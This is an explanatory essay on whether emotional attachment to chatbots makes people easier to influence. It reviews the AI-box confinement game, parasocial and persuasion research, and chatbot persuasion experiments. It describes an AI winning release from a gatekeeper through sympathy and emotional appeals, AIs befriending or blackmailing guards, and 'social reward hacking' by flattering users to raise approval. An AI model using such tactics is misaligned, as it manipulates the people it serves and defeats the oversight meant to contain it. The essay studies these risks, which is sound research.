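# Emotional attachment to chatbots as a way for AI to influence people

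## The AI-box scenario and attachment to chatbots

A person who is emotionally attached to a chatbot seeks its company, turns to it for comfort and feels distress at losing it. Psychologists, computer scientists and AI-safety researchers study this attachment, partly because they worry that someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may trust it, take its advice or act to keep it.

The worry depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people may become attached to chatbots. The second is that attachment may make them easier to influence, so that the same suggestion has more effect on an attached person than on anyone else. For example, a widower might talk to a chatbot every night and miss it badly when the service goes down, but still ignore everything it tells him about his pension.

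Writers on AI safety considered how an AI could influence people through conversation well before today's chatbots existed. In a thought experiment called the AI-box scenario, developers confine an AI so that it can affect the world only by talking to a human gatekeeper, who can release it but is supposed not to. People disagree about whether talk alone could change the gatekeeper's mind.

### The rules of the experiment

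Confinement appeals because it seems to make a powerful AI system safe to use. A completely isolated system would be useless, so someone has to read its output, and that person becomes the weak point. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) defined this as the AI confinement problem and proposed a stricter protocol meant to delay harm from such a system.

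In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned the dispute into a role-play. He was answering a common objection: a gatekeeper who has decided to say no can go on saying no. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk over a private text channel for an agreed minimum time, two hours in his games. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum. After two games Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol, with these main rules:

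- The AI player may lie and may use any form of persuasion inside the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words does not count, and neither does getting a gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may resist by logic, illogic, flat refusal or dropping out of character.
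- The gatekeeper alone decides, and may not consult friends during the game.
- The AI player dictates the result of any test within the story. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept that the AI has supplied one.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

A gatekeeper under these rules is about as forewarned as a person can be. Yudkowsky also played only against people who favoured boxing as a safety measure and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them.

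### Reported results

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. He later played three more, winning the first and losing the other two, according to his summary quoted on Knowledge (XXG), a Wikipedia mirror. Members of LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, then took up the game. Tuxedage reported one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a win as the AI against a long-standing role-play partner. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how Datawitch gave in to a housemate called Ra.

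| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Outcome | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Released | Secret |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Released | Secret |
| After 2002 | Yudkowsky | Three others | Released once, held twice | Secret |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released | Secret, though another LessWrong member read it and confirmed that the players kept to the rules |
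| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Released after 2 hours 32 minutes | Published, with a gap |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Released after about four hours | Secret |

The table overstates the AI side's success. Tuxedage lost at least three other games in 2013, and his advice to gatekeepers assumes that they should win by default. In a comment on Datawitch's account, someone who had won as gatekeeper suspected that people rarely write up games that go as expected, and nobody knows how many such games there have been.

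Yudkowsky wanted the winning approach kept secret because a reader who saw it could always say that it would have failed on him, and because not knowing the method better teaches people that there are methods they don't know about. But the secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell persuasion from other reasons for giving in. A gatekeeper might let the AI out to draw attention to AI risk, or might take a bribe, as another of Datawitch's commenters pointed out. Two more were unimpressed and offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could persuade them to let the AI out. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They make it likely that some forewarned people have given in to a human opponent within hours, but they don't show how often this happens.

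### Sympathy inside the box

In the usual telling, the AI wins by argument or inducement. It promises cures and an end to poverty, or it uses human psychology to work out which message will succeed. Yudkowsky's protocol has no rule about sympathy or liking, although its permission to proceed "by any means necessary" leaves room for both. The usual telling can make the scenario seem to be about clever reasoning, and attachment seem like a new route that was originally overlooked.

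The players' accounts do not support that. Tuxedage tells gatekeepers to resist "any sympathy or empathy" with the AI or the person playing it, and tells AI players that "emotional trickery is the name of the game". He suspects that novelists who can make readers feel for a character would be good at it. He also advises against ever playing against a friend, because a friend knows more about the gatekeeper, can tailor arguments better and attracts more empathy, and because a good AI player may damage the friendship.

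That advice combines two explanations that later evidence has to separate. A friend may succeed because the gatekeeper likes him, or because he knows the gatekeeper's weaknesses. A good salesman, for example, can know a customer well without any bond between them. The two explanations are also hard to separate for a chatbot with a long memory, because it gathers information about its user over the same months in which the bond forms.

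pinkgothic's game shows an emotional appeal at work step by step. Both players expected the AI to lose, and the gatekeeper put its chance of winning at zero. pinkgothic played a friendly AI that wished mainly to leave, against a man whom pinkgothic knew to be compassionate and good at hiding it. Early on, pinkgothic drew on real trust in a partner of several years to make the character trusting too. The main plea was that keeping a thinking being in something like sensory deprivation is cruel and would wear its mind down. From there the argument moved to a remedy that the operators might find convenient: they could restart the AI from a backup whenever it broke down. The character then realised that they might already have done so, many times, and begged to hear that this was the first run.

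The gatekeeper asked a few more questions and released the AI. He would have won at the deadline, which had passed two minutes earlier, but he had not looked at the clock. By pinkgothic's account, he felt that he had run out of arguments or could no longer return to them, so pity was probably not his only reason. He had earlier estimated a 25% chance that a real confined AI would persuade him, and afterwards he raised this to 90%. A colleague of pinkgothic's who reviewed the game as a neutral third party accepted the win, but thought that the agreed backstory, in which competent staff had built the AI, might have made the gatekeeper too trusting.

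Datawitch reveals less, but the available details suggest something similar. Ra "knows me well", Datawitch writes, and so would an AI that had read years of private messages to a friend. The conversation was evidently personal, since the players kept it secret partly because it contained things Datawitch would not want posted. Outsiders cannot tell whether the personal material decided the outcome.

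More general writing on confinement also mentions emotional bonds, though usually as one item in a list. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes "deception, friendship, blackmail, or bribery" among the ways an AI could manipulate its guards. The encyclopedia text on Knowledge (XXG) gives a similar range of tricks, "from befriending to blackmail". It also describes the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI in a woman's body escapes by manipulating a man taking part in an experiment with her. The standard precaution of a bare text terminal is meant partly to keep out emotive sound and images.

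*Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013), comes closest to the concern about chatbots. An oracle AI is a confined system that only answers questions. Armstrong lists the danger of people "simply becoming dependent" on it alongside traps and social engineering. This dependence doesn't require affection, since a person can depend on a calculator, but it builds up through ordinary use, without a decisive conversation.

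The AI-box literature does include some discussion of attachment, since players have used sympathy and general accounts name friendship as a tactic. But little has been written about a bond that grows over weeks of ordinary use, before the AI has asked for anything, in someone who is not on guard. The games cannot fill this gap because a human always played the AI and the gatekeeper knew it. Any trust Tarwedge felt had formed over years with a person.

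### From broadcast personas to chatbots

Research on people's feelings of closeness to media figures began with radio and television. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published an article in *Psychiatry* on the one-sided bonds that audiences form with hosts, announcers and other performers who address them as if in conversation. They called these bonds parasocial relationships. The viewer comes to believe that he knows the performer and may look to him as a friend and adviser, although the performer does not know that the viewer exists.

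One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman talked soothingly to a solitary male listener. Thousands of men wrote in to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl thought such relationships complemented ordinary social life for most people and mattered more to those who were isolated.

For Horton and Wohl, the defining feature of a parasocial exchange was that it ran one way. The performer controlled it, and the viewer could only accept it or switch off. A chatbot fits this definition less well because it replies to what the user has just typed. Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations, and users can correct them, rename them and steer them toward a different character. The feeling may still be one-sided, since nobody has shown that a chatbot shares the bond its user feels. Researchers have kept the word "parasocial" on that basis, but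 findings about television hosts may not apply to a figure that replies.

The first well-known case of people confiding in a program came ten years after Horton and Wohl's article. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects a patient's words back. The program searched each sentence for keywords without any model of what the words meant, split the sentence according to a template, and reassembled the pieces with the pronouns switched, often as a question. When it found no keyword, it produced a neutral prompt or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

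Weizenbaum reported that people nevertheless talked to it about private matters. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's sessions overnight, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. These reactions alarmed him enough that he spent much of his later career warning against giving human roles to computers.

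These are anecdotes, and they concern confiding, which can happen in a single sitting without leading to a lasting bond. ELIZA also gave no advice, so they can't show whether people would have followed it. They do show that people can treat a program as a listener even when they know it is a program.

A companion chatbot is one that a company sells as a friend, partner or character. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a single companion with a name, an avatar and a memory of past conversations. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users write and share characters, from invented friends to figures from novels and games. An assistant chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose system that its maker offers for writing, programming, searching and advice. The distinction lies in how companies present the product, but some people use an assistant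 as a companion, and many ask a companion for practical advice.

### How an attached user differs from a gatekeeper

The most obvious difference between the AI-box game and a companion chatbot is the length of contact. The AI player has only a few hours to win trust and use it. Tuxedage describes the game as a race in which the AI player has to prepare a script and the time limit is a major obstacle. A companion chatbot has no deadline, and its users may talk to it daily for months. Datawitch, worn out by four hours with Ra, imagined doing this for eight hours every day as a job and concluded that resistance would be hopeless. That is a guess about a superhuman opponent, and longer contact could also weaken a chatbot's influence by giving people time to notice its mistakes and tire of its habits.

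Gatekeepers are also warier than most chatbot users. A gatekeeper knows what the AI is after and can resolve in advance to refuse, while people who open a companion app are usually looking for company or amusement and have no position to defend. Wariness may not be strong protection, since Tarwedge lost despite thinking his defeat impossible. But a gatekeeper at least knows which words he must not type, while a user who adopts a chatbot's view of a quarrel with her sister may never notice that there was anything to resist.

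In the AI-box scenario, the AI must persuade one particular person. Adding gatekeepers makes this harder, which is why Yudkowsky suggested a committee as a possible variant. With a public chatbot, more users mean more chances to succeed. Suppose a suggestion works on one person in a thousand. It would nearly always fail against a single gatekeeper, but among ten million users it would succeed with ten thousand. Influencing that many people, or just a few who are unusually attached, could matter even if almost all users were unmoved and the average effect were close to zero.

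The requests made of attached users are also smaller. A gatekeeper has to perform one forbidden act with enormous consequences, while an attached user may only have to stay another ten minutes, renew a subscription, believe a claim about a medicine or protest when a company withdraws a favourite model. Literal release is seldom at stake, since companies connected their chatbots to the internet soon after launching them, though one user has written that he came to want to free the persona he was talking to. People resist small requests less, but it is also less alarming when they agree to them. If attached users pay for another month, that is only weak evidence that they would do something dangerous.

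The AI in the box also has a goal, which is to get out, and any warmth it shows serves that goal. A chatbot could affect an attached user without having such a goal. If a company trains a model on the replies that people rate highly or come back for, the model may become warmer because warmth scores well. Users may then form a bond with it, which may lead them to trust it or make them reluctant to lose it. A user may then accept a wrong answer about a dose of medicine, even though the wrong answer serves no goal of the system's. In other cases, the goal belongs to the company, which wants the subscription, or to a third party that has paid to have a product or a candidate mentioned.

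## How a bond could change beliefs and choices

A person who feels close to a chatbot may trust it more and argue with it less. He may also talk to it more often, consult fewer people, fear losing it, and tell it things that help it tailor its advice. Each of these changes could make him easier to influence, and each could happen without the others. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on friends, salespeople, television characters and social media influencers. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for in chatbot users, but not to predict how large the effect will be.

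### Trust in the source

In 1953 the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues proposed that people accept a message more readily from a source they find credible. Credibility includes expertise, honesty, and goodwill, the sense that the source cares about one's interests. A bond should affect goodwill most directly. A chatbot that asks every evening about a user's sick dog seems to care, and the user may then trust what it says about the vet's bill.

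Trust can also take the place of careful thought. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises two long-standing theories of persuasion, according to which people who lack the motivation or ability to weigh an argument rely on cues such as who is speaking. Attitudes formed this way tend to be less durable, so influence through trust might be strong during a conversation and then fade.

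*Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han and Balabanis, 2023) combined 250 effect sizes from 53 studies and found that credibility was the most robust explanation of influencers' effects. Parasocial theory also helped to explain people's attitudes, but less so their behaviour. The analysis represented this theory by the influencer's attractiveness and similarity to the follower, which may encourage a bond but don't measure the bond itself. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) drew on 135 experiments and found that influencers work indirectly, through credibility and attractiveness. It also found that human influencers were more effective than virtual ones, which are computer-generated characters. Chatbots might therefore influence people less than humans do, although a virtual influencer posts to a crowd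 and a chatbot answers one person.

The evidence that bonds themselves persuade is less consistent. *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) reviewed four decades of research and found that stronger bonds with media figures correlated strongly with persuasive outcomes. But *The Effect of Relational and Interactive Aspects of Parasocial Experiences on Attitudes* (Tukachinsky and Sangalang, 2016) reports that an earlier meta-analysis (Tukachinsky and Tokunaga, 2013) found a small average effect that was not statistically significant, with results varying widely between studies.

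Trust may also come before the bond, with people growing fond of sources they already believe. *COVID-19 messages in sponsored social media posts* cites several studies in which people with a stronger parasocial experience found an influencer more credible and were more inclined to buy. But *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, a review of 281 studies, lists competence, trustworthiness and credibility among the factors researchers use to explain the strength of a bond.

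Intentions are also easier to shift than behaviour. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,531 effect sizes, nearly all of them correlations. Followers' identification with an influencer and his community correlated at 0.54 with their intention to buy and at 0.42 with purchases. In the only sample with sales figures, the correlation was 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero. PsyPost's *Can parasocial relationships with reality TV stars impact health and lifestyle behaviors* (2024) reports a study of viewers of *The Biggest Loser*, an American weight-loss competition. Viewers' bonds with the contestants made no significant difference to how much they exercised or how confident they felt about exercising.

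*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people were more inclined to accept advice from someone they felt close to or resembled. The advisers in these studies were human. Chatbots differ because many users already consider them knowledgeable, and someone may follow a chatbot's tax advice without feeling anything for it.

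### Arguing back

People who feel pushed sometimes do the opposite of what the speaker wants. Psychologists call this reactance, and they distinguish it from counterarguing, which means thinking of objections during the message. Messages from peers feel less controlling than messages from authorities. Some researchers therefore expected audiences to resist a well-liked character less, and a few studies of television drama supported this.

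Tukachinsky and Sangalang tested the idea on 96 American students. Each watched one of four versions of an advertisement asking people to donate jeans to homeless youth. The speaker was either Chace Crawford, a television star whom students in a pilot test felt close to, or an unknown actor of similar age and looks. The speaker either faced the camera and greeted the viewer, or appeared in a still photograph, looking away, while his voice played. The students then rated on seven-point scales their bond with him, how much he seemed to be talking to them personally, how much they resisted the message and how much they agreed with it.

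Students who felt personally addressed were more resistant on average. Among those with a weak bond, each one-point increase in this feeling was associated with 0.62 points more counterarguing and 0.66 points more reactance. Among those with a strong bond, the increases were 0.06 and 0.22, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Students seem to have been irritated when a stranger spoke to them directly, and a bond seems to have removed that irritation. This could matter for chatbots because they constantly address users directly.

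But the bond did not lower resistance on its own, and neither the bond nor the felt interaction significantly affected whether students agreed with the advertisement. The analysis also used students' own ratings of the bond instead of the version the researchers had assigned them. This loses much of the benefit of random assignment, because students who warmed to the actor may already have been less argumentative. Even students who saw the star formed only moderate bonds.

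### Disclosure and tailored advice

Tuxedage advised people never to play the AI-box game against a friend, partly because a friend knows so much about them. A bond could give a chatbot the same advantage if people tell more to something they feel close to. If a woman has told her companion chatbot that doctors missed her mother's cancer, the chatbot could tie a claim about screening to that experience, which a general advertisement would not do.

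Vonschallen and colleagues call this information "user-knowledge", whether a system has it before a conversation or picks it up during one. They cite research in which messages adapted to a person's personality, political ideology or moral outlook were more persuasive than generic ones. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, likewise treats such knowledge and rapport as separate means of persuasion.

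If a chatbot's influence comes from what it knows about the user, deleting its memory should weaken that influence even when the user is as fond of it as before. Deletion should help little if the influence comes from the user's affection, unless it also damages the bond. People can confide in a chatbot without much of a bond, as they did with ELIZA within a few exchanges. And a company with enough data about a customer can tailor its messages to them even if they dislike the company.

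### More conversations and fewer second opinions

A bond also brings people back to the chatbot, and each visit is another chance to influence them. Gausen argues that influence accumulates over time and can grow with repeated exposure, and research on repetition gives this some support. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated statements they had encountered before as truer than new ones, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. But in a 2017 reanalysis of many experiments, Montoya and colleagues found that liking for a repeated stimulus rises at first and then declines. If a companion recommends the same meditation course every night, the user may simply tire of the suggestion.

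The extra conversations would matter more if they replaced conversations with people. Kirk and colleagues worry that easy, agreeable company from an AI could make people worse at handling compromise and conflict with one another. They add that loneliness or poor relationships often precede a stronger attachment to AI, which could start a cycle. Someone with few friends might turn to a chatbot, see those friends even less, and then have nobody to tell him that a business plan the chatbot suggested won't work.

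Classic experiments on conformity and obedience show that people resist pressure more often when others resist too. In Solomon Asch's studies, people went along with a unanimous and plainly wrong group about a third of the time, but far less often when even one other person dissented. In the standard version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants gave what they thought was the maximum electric shock. That fell to 10% when two other people refused to continue. These figures don't carry over to chatbots, which don't exert the same pressure as a unanimous group or a scientist running an experiment. But they do suggest that losing a sceptical friend could affect someone's beliefs and choices more than gaining a persuasive companion would.

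It is unclear whether a bond with a chatbot leads people to lose friends. A meta-analysis by Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant relationship between social deficiencies and parasocial bonds, which are one-sided bonds with media figures. They took this to support the view that these bonds extend people's social lives instead of replacing them. Chatbots may be different because they talk back and take up time people might have spent with a friend, but this needs direct evidence.

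### Fear of losing the relationship

Attached people may also comply because they don't want to lose or spoil the relationship. Kirk and colleagues suggest that users could feel indebted to an AI or want to please it, as they might with a friend. They name three features of close human relationships that people may come to see in a chatbot: each side affects the other, past conversations shape later ones, and no substitute would do. A chatbot's memory makes it harder to replace, because a user who switches to a rival has to start again with one that knows nothing about him.

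An emotional bond can change a person's choices without changing their beliefs. A man may think a chatbot subscription is overpriced but pay for it because he doesn't want to lose the chatbot. Research on television has found a milder form of this feeling. Viewers with stronger bonds to a character report more distress when the relationship ends.

A human partner has more leverage than a chatbot in one respect, because he can leave. A chatbot ordinarily doesn't, and a blogger quoted by Kirk and colleagues said that part of the appeal of the one he fell in love with was that it would never tire of him or "ghost" him. The threat of loss usually comes from the company, which can charge for access, update the chatbot or shut it down. Fear of loss therefore seems better suited to keeping customers than to changing their minds about a subject like vaccines, unless a chatbot makes its affection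 conditional on agreement.

### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from these possibilities. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers usually give the system an account of human goals, called the reward function. People then judge how well the system has met those goals, and their feedback is the reward signal. Much alignment research assumes that the goals exist before the system does anything and don't change while it works.

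A relationship undermines that assumption because it can change both what the user wants and how he judges what he gets. Kirk and colleagues call alignment that accounts for this mutual influence "socioaffective alignment". Imagine a man who starts using a companion app to practise his English. After six months he mainly wants company in the evenings, and he gives the warmest replies the highest ratings. By his ratings the app serves him better than ever, but his conversations with it helped create the preference it now satisfies.

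Kirk and colleagues also describe a way this can go wrong, called social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise some short-term measure, such as conversation length, disclosure or approval, but harm the person's long-term well-being. One example is flattery that an AI learns from training on human approval. They think unintended cases may be the most worrying because they are harder to notice than an attack by a scammer.

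The argument is a good reason not to treat satisfaction ratings as proof that a companion is good for its users, but it doesn't show how much relationships with AI actually change people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues note that this question has received surprisingly little empirical attention. They also suspect that studies of a single persuasive conversation underestimate how much a sustained relationship could influence someone, which is plausible but was untested when they wrote.

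Friends and teachers also change our preferences, often for the better. Kirk and colleagues accept this and say it remains hard to separate legitimate change from undue influence. They want systems to help users recognise patterns that they would not endorse on reflection. That seems sensible, though a long relationship might also affect what someone endorses on reflection.

### Reasons to expect resistance

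The routes described so far are all ways attachment could increase influence. The main theory suggesting the opposite is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn over their lives how persuasion works and who profits from it. When they recognise an attempt, they can scrutinise it, discount it or avoid the source. Attachment might strengthen this resistance, because an attempt to sell something can make a user doubt the motive for earlier kindness. If her companion recommends a mattress, she may wonder whether that was why it had asked about her sleep.

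There is reasonable evidence that disclosing sponsorship weakens its influence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) found that telling people a sponsor had paid for content lowered their opinion of the brand and the source and increased their resistance. Pan and colleagues, however, found that such disclosures had no significant effect on attitudes, engagement or intention to buy. Their data came only from influencer marketing, while Eisend and colleagues also covered sponsorship in television, games and newspapers. The results may differ because followers already assume that influencers take money.

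Pan and colleagues also found that followers who identified more with an influencer were less aware of persuasion attempts, with a standardised coefficient of −0.29 (roughly, 0.29 SD less awareness for each SD of identification). More interaction and self-disclosure by the influencer went with both higher credibility (0.37) and more awareness of persuasion (0.20). If chatbots work similarly, friendly conversation could make a user trust the chatbot more but also make her more alert to persuasion. Her attachment might then determine which effect is stronger.

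However, lower trust doesn't always mean less compliance. In *Sales and Sincerity*, Tuk and colleagues (2009) studied how people respond to a recommendation from someone who gets a financial reward for making it. When the conversation brought to mind the norms of friendship rather than those of selling, people judged the recommender less sincere but were more willing to take up the offer. Perhaps people find it awkward to refuse a friend even when they doubt the friend's motives. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this greater willingness, and could also miss it among users attached to a chatbot.

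Finally, there is little direct evidence that liking someone makes people comply. The psychologist Robert Cialdini made liking one of his principles of influence, but few experiments have isolated its effect on compliance. In a 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies, Randall Gordon found that flattery and similar tactics made the people who used them better liked but didn't reliably get them what they wanted. People can also love a relative and still ignore that relative's political advice.

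### Measuring what a bond adds

To find out whether a bond makes people easier to influence, researchers need to compare how far the same message moves people with and without one. Let Y be the average outcome in a group, such as agreement with a claim on a 100-point scale. The quantity of interest is then:

[Y(bond, message) − Y(bond, no message)] − [Y(no bond, message) − Y(no bond, no message)]

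The first bracket is the message's effect on people with a bond, and the second is its effect on everyone else. The difference between them is the interaction effect. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | With the message | Without the message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| No bond | 56 | 50 | 6 |

In this example, the bond accounts for 2 of the 8 points by which the message shifts attached users. A study that gave the message only to attached users and reported the 8-point shift would badly mislead readers about the bond's effect. Tukachinsky and Sangalang's experiment cannot show how much the advertisement influenced the students, because all of them watched it.

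Small interactions are hard to detect. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the message's average effect. In the example, the average effect is 7 points and the interaction is 2 points, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect would take 49 times as many participants. A null result from a hundred students is therefore weak evidence that a bond adds nothing.

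The formula also leaves out some ways a bond could matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each suggestion moves every user by half a point, attached or not, and that the effects add up. The interaction for any one message is then zero. But if attached users hear 12 suggestions a month and other users hear 4, the attached users move by 6 points and the others by 2. An experiment that shows everyone a single message would miss this difference.

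Earlier influence can even make the interaction negative. If months of conversation have already raised attached users' agreement to 56, and the message raises it to 60, the message has shifted them by 4 points. It still shifts people without a bond by 6 points. The interaction is then 4 − 6 = −2, even though the attached users agree more than anyone else, and do so because of the chatbot.

### Why a correlation proves little

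The easiest study to run is a survey that asks users how attached they are to a chatbot and how often they follow its advice. A positive correlation would be unsurprising even if attachment had no effect on whether users follow advice, because good advice might have caused the attachment, or a third factor might have caused both.

General trustfulness could explain why attached users follow a chatbot's advice more often. In a hypothetical group of 100 trusting users and 100 wary ones, 60 of the trusting users and 20 of the wary ones become attached. Half of the trusting users and a tenth of the wary ones follow the chatbot's advice, whether or not they are attached. Among the 80 attached users, 32 follow the advice, which is 40%. Among the 120 others, 28 do, which is 23%. In a survey, attached users would appear much more compliant, even though attachment had no effect on whether they followed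 the advice.

Putting these figures into the formula doesn't solve the problem. If nobody would have taken the action without the advice, the interaction is 17 percentage points, all of it due to trustfulness. The subtraction removes differences in how likely people were to act without the advice, but not differences in how easily advice sways them. Adjusting statistically for trustfulness would help if researchers could measure it well, but age, loneliness, experience with computers and factors they had not thought of could still bias the result.

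Random assignment would solve this problem, but researchers can't assign people to feel attached. They can assign people to a warmer or colder chatbot, or to a month of daily conversation or none, and then test both groups with the same message. But warm wording might persuade people who feel no bond, and over a month of conversation users also learn what the chatbot is good at, while the chatbot can learn about them. Researchers can also recruit people who already use a chatbot and choose at random which ones receive a message from it. This gives a sound estimate of the message's effect on attached users and on the rest, but any difference between the two effects could still come from the kind of people who become attached.

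## Single-session experiments on warmth and persuasion

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion, including those that compare a warmer chatbot with a colder one, take less than an hour and recruit people who have never talked to that chatbot before. They provide good evidence that chatbots can change strangers' minds by argument, but little evidence that added warmth helps. They are less informative about attachment, which usually takes longer to form.

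### Persuasion by argument alone

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

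A model told only to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the best result of eight strategies. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask about a person's experiences and listen without judging, did worse than the basic instruction. It is probably the closest of the eight to building rapport, so this is some evidence against the idea that a sympathetic manner persuades. However, a model that spends nine minutes asking questions also has less time to make its case.

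Strategies that led models to make more factual claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But the number of claims may not fully explain the persuasion. In one test, a system generated at least 12 replies at each turn, predicted how far each would shift the person's opinion, and sent the best one. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the effect but only about one claim per conversation. One extra claim would account for only about 0.3 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or a more agreeable tone.

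Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on further details such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. This weakens the idea that attached users are easier to persuade because the chatbot knows more about them. Still, a companion chatbot learns much more about a user from a year of conversations about their marriage and health than these models could learn from a paragraph about tax policy.

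A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift produced by one model, GPT-4o, remained. The newest models in the experiments date from spring 2025, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Chatbots can therefore be very persuasive without any bond, and any influence from attachment would add to this.

### Adding warmth to the same arguments

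To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and change only how the chatbot delivers them. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) did this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city that wanted to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

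Every assistant used the same counterarguments. The warm version added a friendly greeting, praise for the question and emojis. Another version related the arguments to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, a technique the researchers call contextualisation. Some participants got both features and some got neither.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
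|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Contextualised | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm and contextualised | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The plain assistant produced the largest shift. After adjustment for differences between participants, warmth alone reduced the shift by 7.7 points and contextualisation alone reduced it by 7.6. The assistant with both did not differ significantly from the plain one. None of this had a detectable effect on the budget decision.

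The evidence that warmth brought no large benefit is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Averaged over the contextualised and uncontextualised versions, warmth changed the shift by −1.9 points (95% confidence interval −6.5 to 2.8), so the true effect could be a moderate loss or a small gain. Comparisons between two individual groups had a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way, and cutting that to 2 points would take roughly eleven times as many people. Warmth and contextualisation also made the answers easier to read, and contextualisation made them about 21 words longer. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor contextualisation had a significant effect on its own.

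They suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and that praise and personal references may have looked like a sales technique. The second explanation fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which people become more resistant when they notice an attempt to persuade them. Neither explanation has been tested here. Participants rated the warm assistants 5.4 out of 7 for warmth, against 4.5 for the others, but didn't trust the warm ones more.

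Participants who considered the assistant honest and unbiased moved further from the experts, while those who felt secure and comfortable relying on it moved less. This hints that comfort was not what made people persuadable. But the researchers measured trust after the conversation, and the two kinds of trust overlapped heavily, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

Earlier research suggests that warmth matters more. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who perceived a chatbot as warmer donated more to the charity it was promoting, and another in which warmth made people more willing to accept an AI's answers when they were very uncertain. The donation result is a correlation, and people may describe a chatbot as warm because it has persuaded them. The uncertainty result may be more important, since a flood budget in an imaginary city gives participants little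 to worry about, and someone waiting for a biopsy result might respond differently to warmth.

### How companion-like behaviour looks to outsiders

Companion chatbots do much more than use greetings and emojis. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) studied a wider range of behaviour, including validating a user's feelings, claiming emotions or a personal history, and claiming a relationship with the user. They had a language model write 2,240 short conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot. People then read the conversations and rated the chatbot. The first study had 628 raters in the United States, and the second had 3,646 in the United States, the UK, India and Nigeria.

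Companion-like behaviour made the chatbot less likable and less trusted as a source of information in both studies. In the second study, raters also found the chatbot less humanlike and felt less willing to confide in it. The effects were small, with coefficients between −0.03 and −0.13. Women and older people reacted more negatively in the American study.

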